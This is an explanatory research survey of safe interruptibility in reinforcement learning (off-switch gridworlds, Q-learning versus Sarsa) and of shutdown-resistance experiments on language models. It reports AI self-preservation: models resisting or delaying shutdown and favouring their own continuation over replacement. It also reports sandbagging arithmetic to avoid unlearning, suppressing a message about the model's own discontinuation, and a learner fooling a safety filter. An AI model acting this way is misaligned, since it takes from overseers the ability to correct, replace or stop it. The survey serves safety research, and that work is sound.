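*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. The designers got the reward right, but the interruptions made the outdoor job look worse than it is.

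Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its surroundings. While the interruption lasts, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as "stop" or "step back from the cliff". Its behaviour is then a mixture:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h).

Here h is the history so far, π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(h) is the probability that h triggers a call for interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button, and θ limits how often the call takes effect. I and θ both belong to the robot, so the override rule is on the agent's side of the boundary. But π remains separate, so an observer can still check whether interruptions change it.

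A learner is safely interruptible if π approaches the policy that would be best without further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several learners at once, points out that any policy can be made interruptible, but doing so may change what the system learns. The warehouse robot always stops when it rains, but it is safely interruptible only if it also continues to prefer the outdoor job.

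A learner that maximises the reward it actually receives can fail this test. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a learner gets a reward of 0.9 a step if it stays where it is, or 1 a step if it moves through a state where an interruption may force it into a move worth 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving on is worth 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75, so the learner stays where it is and is never interrupted.

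Whether a real algorithm behaves like this depends on its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from executing action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, but they estimate that value differently. Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state, as if the best action were sure to follow, whereas Sarsa uses the entry for the action executed next, which may be the overseer's.

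Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it is changed slightly so that, during an interruption, it draws the next action from the robot's own policy instead of using the one the overseer imposed.

These proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who always stopped the robot at the cliff edge would prevent that, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. Under one of the schedules used in the proofs, a call for interruption takes effect at most 90% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 99% on the ten-thousandth. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also notes that the method works only if the schedule is slow enough. The guarantee is awkward in practice because it depends on sometimes letting the robot do what the overseer wants to stop.

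Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. They leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and are unsure about methods that search directly for a good policy.

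### The off switch and the whisky

Researchers at DeepMind built the warehouse corridor in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to test for this problem. Their robot earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the robot until the episode ends, and the button that disables this interruption lies off the direct route.

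Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 14 (these lengths are invented). On the direct route, the robot gets a reward of 42 if nothing stops it and −100 if something does, an average of −29. On the button route, it always gets 36. A learner that maximises its actual reward should therefore press the button, while one that ignores interruptions takes the direct route because it expects 42.

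In a second grid, the robot can collect gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The whisky, like the off switch, replaces the actions the robot would have chosen, but here the designers want the robot to foresee this effect and avoid the whisky.

The researchers trained two algorithms that use small neural networks. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to disable the off switch, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. In the whisky grid, Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update rule learned to walk around it.

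Rainbow's indifference to the off switch depended on which action the program recorded when the interruption held the robot in place. The program had to record the action that was executed ("up", into a wall), not the one the robot had chosen ("left"). If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that going left in that cell often fails, and would have had a reason to press the button.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, though later work showed that this explanation was not quite right. Sarsa and A2C are on-policy and learn the value of the behaviour they actually produce, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about the best policy while following another.

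### What each update rule leaves out

Langlois and Everitt studied these cases with the model of standing overrides described earlier, which they call a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds the override rule to an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for the next state, a reward for each step and a discount on later rewards. The usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same policies in the ordinary model, but not in the modified one.

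Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they bring:

π = argmax E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ | π],

where γ is the discount factor and Rₜ is the reward at step t. Evolution strategies work roughly like this. They try out variants of a policy, score complete episodes and move towards the variants that did best. Any effect of an override shows up in the score, so the search favours policies that do well under the override rule, whether by yielding to it or by defeating it.

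Q-learning changes one entry of its table at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here a is the executed action, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The formula does not include the override rule. Overrides affect which entries the algorithm updates and how often, but not the values the entries approach. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ends up with the best policy for a world without overrides, provided it keeps visiting every combination of state and action.

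Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′) for an action a′ drawn from the learner's own policy, whether or not the learner gets to take that action. As the policy comes to choose the action with the highest Q-value nearly every time, this becomes the same as taking the maximum, so virtual Sarsa also ends up ignoring overrides. But it is on-policy, so the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* fails.

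Empirical Sarsa uses the action executed in s′, so its estimates of the future include later overrides. But it chooses its present action by comparing the value of each action if carried out, which does not account for the chance that an override will replace the chosen action. It may also have no stable solution, because changing the policy can change the overrides, which changes the values and then the policy again.

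An invented example shows how the algorithms differ. A robot can take a detour worth 5.5 or enter a corridor, where going fast is worth 10 and going slowly is worth 6. When it chooses to go fast, an overseer makes it stop half the time, and stopping is worth 0.

| Algorithm | Value it gives the corridor | Route | Choice in the corridor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Corridor | Fast | 5 |
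| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Corridor | Fast | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | Detour | Would go fast | 5.5 |
| Reward maximisation | 6 | Corridor | Slow | 6 |

Empirical Sarsa learns from experience that the corridor brings a reward of only 5, but its estimates don't link this to the choice to go fast. It has an incentive to seek out situations where overrides have less effect, but not to reduce overrides in the present step. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, and here it leads the robot to yield to the overseer by slowing down. If the robot could disable the overseer's control by giving up less than 4 in reward, reward maximisation would lead it to do that and go fast.

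An experiment with three options, worth 1, 0 and −1, confirmed the difference between the last two rows. The override rule favoured whichever options the policy was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option, which the rule executed only about 2% of the time, and they earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies chose the worst option 65% of the time and the best only 2% of the time, and earned 0.55.

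Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. It chose the two better options about equally often and earned −0.54, less than any of the other methods. They did not work out how REINFORCE responds to overrides in general, so their theory does not cover policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C.

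### Results in the two grids

Langlois and Everitt then ran four algorithms in slightly simplified versions of the two grids, storing the value of each position separately instead of using neural networks. In the off-switch grid, an interruption moved the robot into an extra cell that it could not leave, so the override rule depended only on where the robot was. They shrank the whisky grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2. After the robot drank the whisky, a random move replaced its choice 90% of the time. They biased these moves away from the gold because random moves do less harm in such a small grid.

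They report 15 training runs of 100 million steps for each algorithm, but their appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million. The table shows which way each trained policy was more likely to go at the first point where it had a choice.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

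None of the four learners did what the designers wanted in both grids. Those that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because they estimated the value of the route to the gold as if their chosen actions would still be carried out after drinking. The others avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, because they took the loss of control into account in both cases. All four algorithms treat a supervisor who stops the robot and a drink that makes it stumble as the same kind of thing, a rule that replaces chosen actions.

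Each algorithm's final policies agreed across runs, although virtual Sarsa sometimes switched strategies during training in the off-switch grid. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate, which they used because learners with the standard rate were extremely slow to learn how much a permanent interruption reduced reward. In a further task, where a supervisor decided whether to step in by simulating the learner's policy, the algorithms again differed as expected from their update rules.

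A designer can get the desired behavior in both grids by recording the two kinds of override differently. When a supervisor steps in, the program records the executed action, and Q-learning leaves the switch alone. After the robot drinks the whisky, the program records the chosen action, so Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends on nothing about the policy except its choice in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. The designer also has to know in advance which overrides are human control and which are damage.

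### An agent that does not adapt to overrides

If someone moves the goal in the off-switch grid, or opens a shorter passage, and runs Q-learning again, it will find the new best route. Because its policy changes when its actions have different consequences, Q-learning together with its training process is an agent in the informal sense of Kenton and colleagues. But the learned policy stays the same if someone raises the chance of interruption from 50% to 90%, or disconnects the button, so the causal graph has no arrow from the override rule to the policy.

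Kenton and colleagues drew such an arrow because an optimal system would use what it knows about the override rule. The Q-learner does not use this information, and with the invented route lengths it averages −29 when it could have averaged 36. Q-learning therefore violates the correctness theorem's assumption that agents respond optimally to every change, and the arrow follows from that assumption rather than from agency itself.

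The procedure also fails to label the learner's choice a decision, because the arrow from the reward's mechanism fails the second condition. In the diagram that Kenton and colleagues use for overrides, the chosen action affects the world only through the executed one. To check for a terminal arrow, an experimenter cuts that link, for example by letting a random device make every move regardless of what the learner chooses. An optimal agent would then stop responding to changes in the reward, because its choices would no longer affect how much reward it gets. Q-learning would still learn from the random moves which ones bring reward, so its policy would keep following the reward when the experimenter moved it.

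If the model has only one variable for the action, the experimenter has to make the moves themselves ineffective. The Q-learner's estimates for all actions then become equal, and with a fixed way of breaking ties, its policy stops responding to the reward, so the procedure now detects the agent. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their conditions and Q-learning's update rule. Studying resistance requires including the override in the model, and a researcher who does this can therefore fail to detect an agent that is indifferent to the override.

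Indifference is also weaker than accepting control. A Q-learning agent has no incentive to press the button to avoid interruption, but it would press it if the button itself brought enough reward to outweigh the detour. It also would not prepare for an interruption, because it acts as if nobody will ever stop it. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off every night at two, which should not resist but should leave its work in a state where the pause does little harm. They expect that this may need a completely different solution.

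### After control returns

Work in 2025 and 2026 has tried other remedies and larger tasks. Hudson changed the goal instead of the update rule, rewarding learners as if they had refused every request. In grids like the one with the off switch, learners trained this way accepted shutdown, while standard training produced incorrigible behaviour even in very basic grids.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action model to learners that cannot see everything they need. A simulated drone must cross an area 20 metres square among ten other aircraft. It can track at most three at a time, and it sees the direction of its destination for only 5 steps in every 45. It therefore depends on memory, which its neural network carries from step to step. A network without memory succeeded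 about 10% of the time, even with only three other aircraft.

During training, a supervisor sometimes took over the steering for up to two seconds, while the drone's network kept proposing actions that were not carried out. Conrad and colleagues removed those steps from the part of the update that makes successful actions more likely, so that the results of the supervisor's steering did not make the network's proposals more or less likely. The other part of the algorithm, which predicts future reward, still learned from the whole flight, so its predictions included the effects of overrides, as empirical Sarsa's do.

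They then tested the finished policies in pairs of simulated flights that began identically, one with an override and one without. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or just after it, because the supervisor might have caused it. In 23% of the remaining pairs, the drone failed with the override but succeeded without it. In 15%, it collided only in the flight with the override. This was partly because the supervisor had left the drone somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, but the override also disturbed the drone's memory. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one, leaving the drone's position unchanged, collisions rose by 4.6%.

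One long override did more harm than several short ones. In a separate test with a single 20-step override, the drone failed in the interrupted flight but not the uninterrupted one in 48% of pairs. With four 5-step overrides, this happened in about 30% of pairs. Wiping the drone's memory when the override ended made collisions more common, because it also erased information the drone still needed.

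Three redesigned networks did better. Each also received the action it had last proposed and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Failures caused by overrides fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%, and collisions from 15% to between 4% and 6%. In 40 flights per design where a human operator took over, failures fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%.

The drone's policy was fixed during these tests, so its mistakes after an override don't mean that it was adapting or resisting. They show that a single override can change what a system does next even if the system has no incentive to respond. The drones flew more safely when they could tell that they had been interrupted. This remedy conflicts with the earlier approach, which aimed for learners that behave as if no one had interrupted them.

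Information about overrides could in principle help a system avoid them, but the experiment was not designed to detect this. In training, the overrides began at random times, so the drone could not make them less frequent. Conrad and colleagues also caution that their simulated world is flat and simplified, that only one person took part as an operator, and that more training runs would make the results more reliable.

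### What small worlds cannot show

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa apply to learners that store a separate value for every combination of state and action and keep visiting all of them. In a grid with a few dozen positions, 100 million steps are ample for this. A learner in a larger world encounters most situations once or never, and has to estimate their value from similar ones. Rainbow's results suggest that the predictions can still hold when the learner uses a small neural network, but Rainbow was tested on a grid of the same size.

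Overrides make the gap worse because the learner doesn't see the effects of the actions they prevent. Langlois and Everitt note that when someone else can replace a learner's actions, random exploration does not guarantee that the learner will see the effects of every action. If a supervisor always stops a car from leaving the road, the car never learns what happens when it does. Q-learning then has no basis for estimating the value of leaving the road, and the car needs that estimate to stay on the road once the supervisor is gone.

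The grids also offer only one way to resist, a button the designers put there. A learner that doesn't use it might still resist where other ways exist, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. Langlois and Everitt cite a less clear-cut case, in which William Saunders and colleagues trained a filter to block a learner's dangerous actions and the learner found inputs that fooled the filter.

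These learners discover the value of the button by trial and error, after the supervisor has stopped them many times and the world has reset each time. To resist a shutdown that happens only once, a system would have to foresee it from general knowledge or from training on other tasks, which none of these algorithms can do.

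## Which part of a system adapts, and what shutdown tests of language models show

A thermostat fails the causal test for agency because it would follow the same rule even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about that change. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent.

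In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes when its actions start to have different effects. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

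In the online discussion of this work, Everitt used the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. People qualify because they can adapt to new surroundings without evolving again. An ant probably doesn't quite qualify. Everitt called his thoughts on this half-developed and offered no definition.

### Interference before and after training ends

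A policy can absorb human interference only while it is still changing. Suppose the mouse on the ice stops learning after several thousand trials, and the person with the mechanical arm then changes what they do. Using the earlier values, and a loss of 0.10 for chewing through the arm's cable, the mouse does as follows:

| During training | What the mouse learns | After training | Value of what it does | Best available value |
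|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arm | Head right | The arm moves it three times in four, cable out of reach | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| The arm moves it three times in four, cable out of reach | Head left | No arm | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The arm moves it three times in four, cable within reach | Chew the cable, then head right | Arm disconnected | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A mouse that has learned to yield or resist keeps doing so after the interference has ended. It still yields to a person who has left, or still chews the cable of an arm that no longer works. Some algorithms learn nothing from overrides even during training. Q-learning is one example, if the program records the actions that were actually carried out.

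The test for purposeful resistance removes the effect of interference on the objective and checks whether the resistance stops. The result is harder to interpret when the policy is frozen. If an experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to be on either side, the frozen mouse will still chew the cable. It will seem to chew because it likes the taste, even though it learned to chew to get cheese. To find out why it learned to chew, the experimenter has to retrain it under the new conditions.

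Psychologists use a similar procedure, called outcome devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed action from habit. They train an action that earns some outcome and then make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habitual one continues because a familiar cue triggers it. By this standard, the frozen mouse chews from habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes the same experiment for AI agents. Experimenters can either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. According to the paper, an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about how it chose.

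### Fixed weights and changing context

Telling an agent about a change works only if the agent can use the information, as language models often can. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. But its behaviour also depends on its context, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results.

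A frozen mouse with a memory can change its behaviour while following a fixed rule. Suppose the mouse has ten trials per session, and the arm either moves it every time it heads right or never moves it. The table gives the average number of trials in which the mouse finds the cheese.

| Fixed rule | Arm working | Arm off |
|---|---|---|
| Always head right | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Always head left | 3.0 | 3.0 |
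| Head right until the arm moves it, then left | 2.8 | 7.0 |

Whether the mouse with the memory adapts depends on what counts as a round, since a mechanism is whatever stays fixed within a round. If each trial is a round, the memory is part of the policy, and the policy changes once the arm has moved the mouse. If the whole session is a round, the memory is something the mouse observes, and its policy never changes. Similarly, a language model's policy is fixed if it consists of the weights alone, but the model may adapt if the policy also includes what it has read.

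An experimenter can tell a language model, as they could tell a person, that its actions now have different consequences. A change in the model's behaviour does not by itself show that it acts for the sake of an outcome, because models also copy patterns in their context. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studied agents that gradually depart from their assigned goal. In one experiment, the researchers replaced an agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings, then checked whether it returned to its instructions or kept producing random strings. They concluded that copying, rather than the length of the context, drives the drift.

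### How fully models pursue a goal they are given

Shutdown can set back a model's goal only if the model is pursuing one. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models do this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, using the capability-adjusted score described earlier:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

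Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model achieves 16.2 cm, its score is 0.6.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate what a model could achieve, they tested its skills separately and simulated the result of combining them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

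Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

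In another task, the tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores generally rebuilt more, apart from the Gemini models. This measures persistence after a setback, not resistance to a person. The scores cover only goals stated in the prompt, so a low score does not rule out a goal acquired in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) made controlled changes to an agent's environment. Changes that left the task equally difficult had little effect on the agent's goal-directed behaviour, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals did affect it. A model can therefore pursue a goal fairly reliably and still respond to irrelevant cues.

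### Shutdown during an unfinished task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would let someone shut them down before they had finished a task. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

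When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt said that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. The results show that compliance depends on instructions. They do not show whether the models resisted in order to finish the task, because the prompts changed what the models were supposed to do, but shutdown left the task unfinished in every case.

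Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) used a similar set-up and did vary the effect of shutdown on the task. Researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| When shutdown comes | Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| During the task | Allow the shutdown | 84% |
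| During the task | Shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| During the task | As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| After the task | No advance instruction about shutdown | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so Gemini, with its 7% compliance rate, did not necessarily resist in the other 93% of runs. In many of them, it tried to submit answers early or save work, which is a way of adapting to the shutdown without making it less likely or less effective.

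This experiment comes closest of those described here to the test for purposeful resistance. The researchers moved the shutdown to the end of the task, so that it no longer affected the work. The model could tell that its work was finished, and its behaviour changed. A model that disliked shutdown for its own sake might be expected to resist after finishing too. But moving the shutdown also removed the conflict between two instructions, so the result fits both a model that wanted to finish its task and a model that was unsure which instruction mattered more.

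Google DeepMind favours ambiguous instructions as the explanation for shutdown resistance, because making the priorities clear eliminated it even when the model expected to be wiped. A reader objected in a comment below the post that the models may well recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but give explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators replied that the results can be explained by a model that follows instructions and sees that shutdown would interrupt its current task, without a general tendency to preserve itself.

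A model's resistance to shutdown can be both purposeful and partly due to ambiguous instructions. If its objective is to do what the user wants, unclear instructions may lead it to conclude that the user wants the task finished no matter what, and it may resist shutdown for that reason. Clarifying the instructions changes the objective, so shutdown no longer sets it back. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could keep the mid-task shutdown and the original instructions but tell the model that a colleague has its answers and will finish the work. A model that resisted to get the task done should now comply, while one that was confused about priorities might not. Google DeepMind did not report a condition like this.

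Gerson and Aditya's *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) found that ambiguity played a similar role in a test where models could avoid retraining by doing badly. The models read that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would stop their deployment and lead to "unlearning". DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and in its reasoning it often interpreted the instructions as a request to do badly. In two revised versions of the test, this share fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. With the changes combined, o3's share fell from 31.6% to zero.

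Gerson and Aditya conclude that the models had been confused about what the user wanted. But their revisions also moved the warning about consequences to a less prominent place or marked it as meant only for developers, so the models may have paid less attention to the threat. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the general point that concerning behaviour can arise from confusion and so does not by itself establish a harmful motive.

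### Shutdown requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests models in more ordinary settings by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work. The model reads the recording up to that point and gives the next response. In Carey and Everitt's terms, this measures obedience, because the experimenter sets the request instead of waiting for someone to make one.

The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations with real developers). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, giving 63,000 tests. The models could check a request's digital signature to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. The non-compliance rate was 3.6% for the command-line tasks, 1.4% for the developer conversations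 and 0.8% for the software repairs.

In an earlier set of runs, the models could not check who had sent a request. The researchers also hid false requests in files and other data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The models were supposed to ignore these requests.

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped for false requests |
|---|---|---|---|
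| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench. Without a way to check requests, Qwen often ignored genuine ones but never obeyed a false one, while Gemini usually obeyed both kinds. Some non-compliance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. Even when a check was available, doubt about the request was the most common stated reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, and models gave it in 39% of non-compliant responses. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and in few of them did the model use the check.

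Suspicion can't explain every case, since 61% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model said that the task came first. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. A separate AI model classified these reasons, and the researchers caution that the reasons don't establish the agents' underlying motives.

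The test did not systematically vary how much shutdown would harm the task. The closest it came was a request stating that the team that wanted the work had cancelled it and would not use the model's changes. This request had the lowest non-compliance rate in each of the three collections, as one would expect if models resist in order to finish useful work. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. But the rate was only 0.4% for an emergency halt from a human overseer, which left the value of the work unchanged. The wording or apparent authority of a request may therefore matter as much as its effect on the task.

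The evidence from the timing of requests is also mixed. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of the recordings to 1.2% for those near the end, and more responses claimed that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it expressed less suspicion later.

The models' goals all came from their instructions, so the test says little about goals they may have acquired in training.

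### Varying the threat

Other experiments vary the model's reason to misbehave while keeping the opportunity. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. In one scenario, an assistant that selects important messages for a chief executive can leave out one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied whether the AI faced a threat, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything.

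Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether misbehaviour would work, much as the person disconnects the arm to check whether the mouse still chews the cable. A model that suppresses a message to save itself should have no reason to do so if the message makes no difference. The researchers found only a small effect, which they interpret as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences. They add that their scenarios often mentioned only subtly whether misbehaviour would work, and that they don't know whether the models understood this. The effect may therefore be small because models missed the information.

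Threats to the AI had a less consistent effect than stated goals or conflicts with people's goals. Where stated goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Each changed the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. But explicit instructions not to act against people's wishes also had large effects, and features related to the models' incentives explained only about half of the variation that the researchers could account for.

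Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This avoids the easy mistake of adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then removing the threat to measure its effect. Misbehaviour would probably decrease even if the threat had no effect on it, because the scenario was tuned with the threat in place.

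*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios with threats such as shutdown, a changed objective or loss of access to data. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the harmful option 62% of the time when it had both a threat and an opportunity, and 35% when it had only the opportunity. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate was 14% with the threat and 18% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was below 1% in both cases.

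Gemini's behaviour is at least partly consistent with resistance to a threat, whereas GPT-5.4 mini's isn't. However, the averages combine shutdown with four other kinds of threat, and the models had to discover the threat while working. Gemini 3 Flash showed full awareness of its situation in only 30% of responses, so a model that behaved the same in both conditions may not have noticed the difference between them.

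In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model considered 1,000 such choices twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. A model showed "self-preservation bias" if it favoured keeping the installed system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of cases, and rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning.

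A model that answered at random would show this pattern in a quarter of cases. It would vote against itself in both roles just as often, but Migliarini and colleagues report that this is extremely rare, so chance is not the main explanation. The models may still have been playing their assigned role, since a model that favors whichever system it represents would show the same bias without any interest in its own survival. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering reduced its rate from 86% to 42%, which suggests that much of the bias was a hasty reaction to the role.

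### Trained habit

A model might argue against shutdown because its training contained many examples of doing so. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) deliberately trained models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples contained arguments that shutdown or replacement would lose things such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new conversations on topics such as shutdown, migration and being locked out of a system.

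The behaviour carried over to the new situations. In one conversation, a model scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it clearly argued for its own continuation, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. Ordinary training could create a similar habit by rewarding models for completing tasks whatever gets in the way. Such a model might try to continue after being asked to stop, even when nothing more depends on its work.

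Outcome devaluation could distinguish this habit from purposeful resistance. If an experimenter clearly told a model that nobody needed the result any more, a model resisting shutdown to produce that result should stop resisting, whereas a model acting from habit might continue. Gemini's full compliance after finishing its task is weak evidence against a general habit of avoiding shutdown, but not against a habit of finishing tasks, since there was no task left to trigger it.

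Different training examples may change a habit of resisting shutdown even if the model's goals stay the same. But if the resistance serves a goal, developers need to change that goal or make sure that shutdown doesn't set it back.

### Awareness of being tested

Telling a model about a change is useful only if the model believes it. Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle in 33% of its non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of its non-compliant runs, which were fewer, after it had been told to allow the shutdown. In those runs, Gemini may have been trying to solve the puzzle it thought the researchers had set. Its compliance when told that it would be wiped is also weaker evidence if it didn't believe the threat.

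A model's awareness of being tested can distort comparisons between conditions as well as overall rates. Järviniemi and colleagues found that threats and goal conflicts made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. When researchers change a model's incentives, they may therefore also change whether it thinks the situation is real, and a cautious model may behave better only because it suspects a test.

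*ShutdownMod* reduced this problem by using recordings of real work. Two other AI models estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. For SWE-chat, their average estimate was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. The averages for the other two collections were above 0.9 even before the request. The models under test may have judged the transcripts differently.
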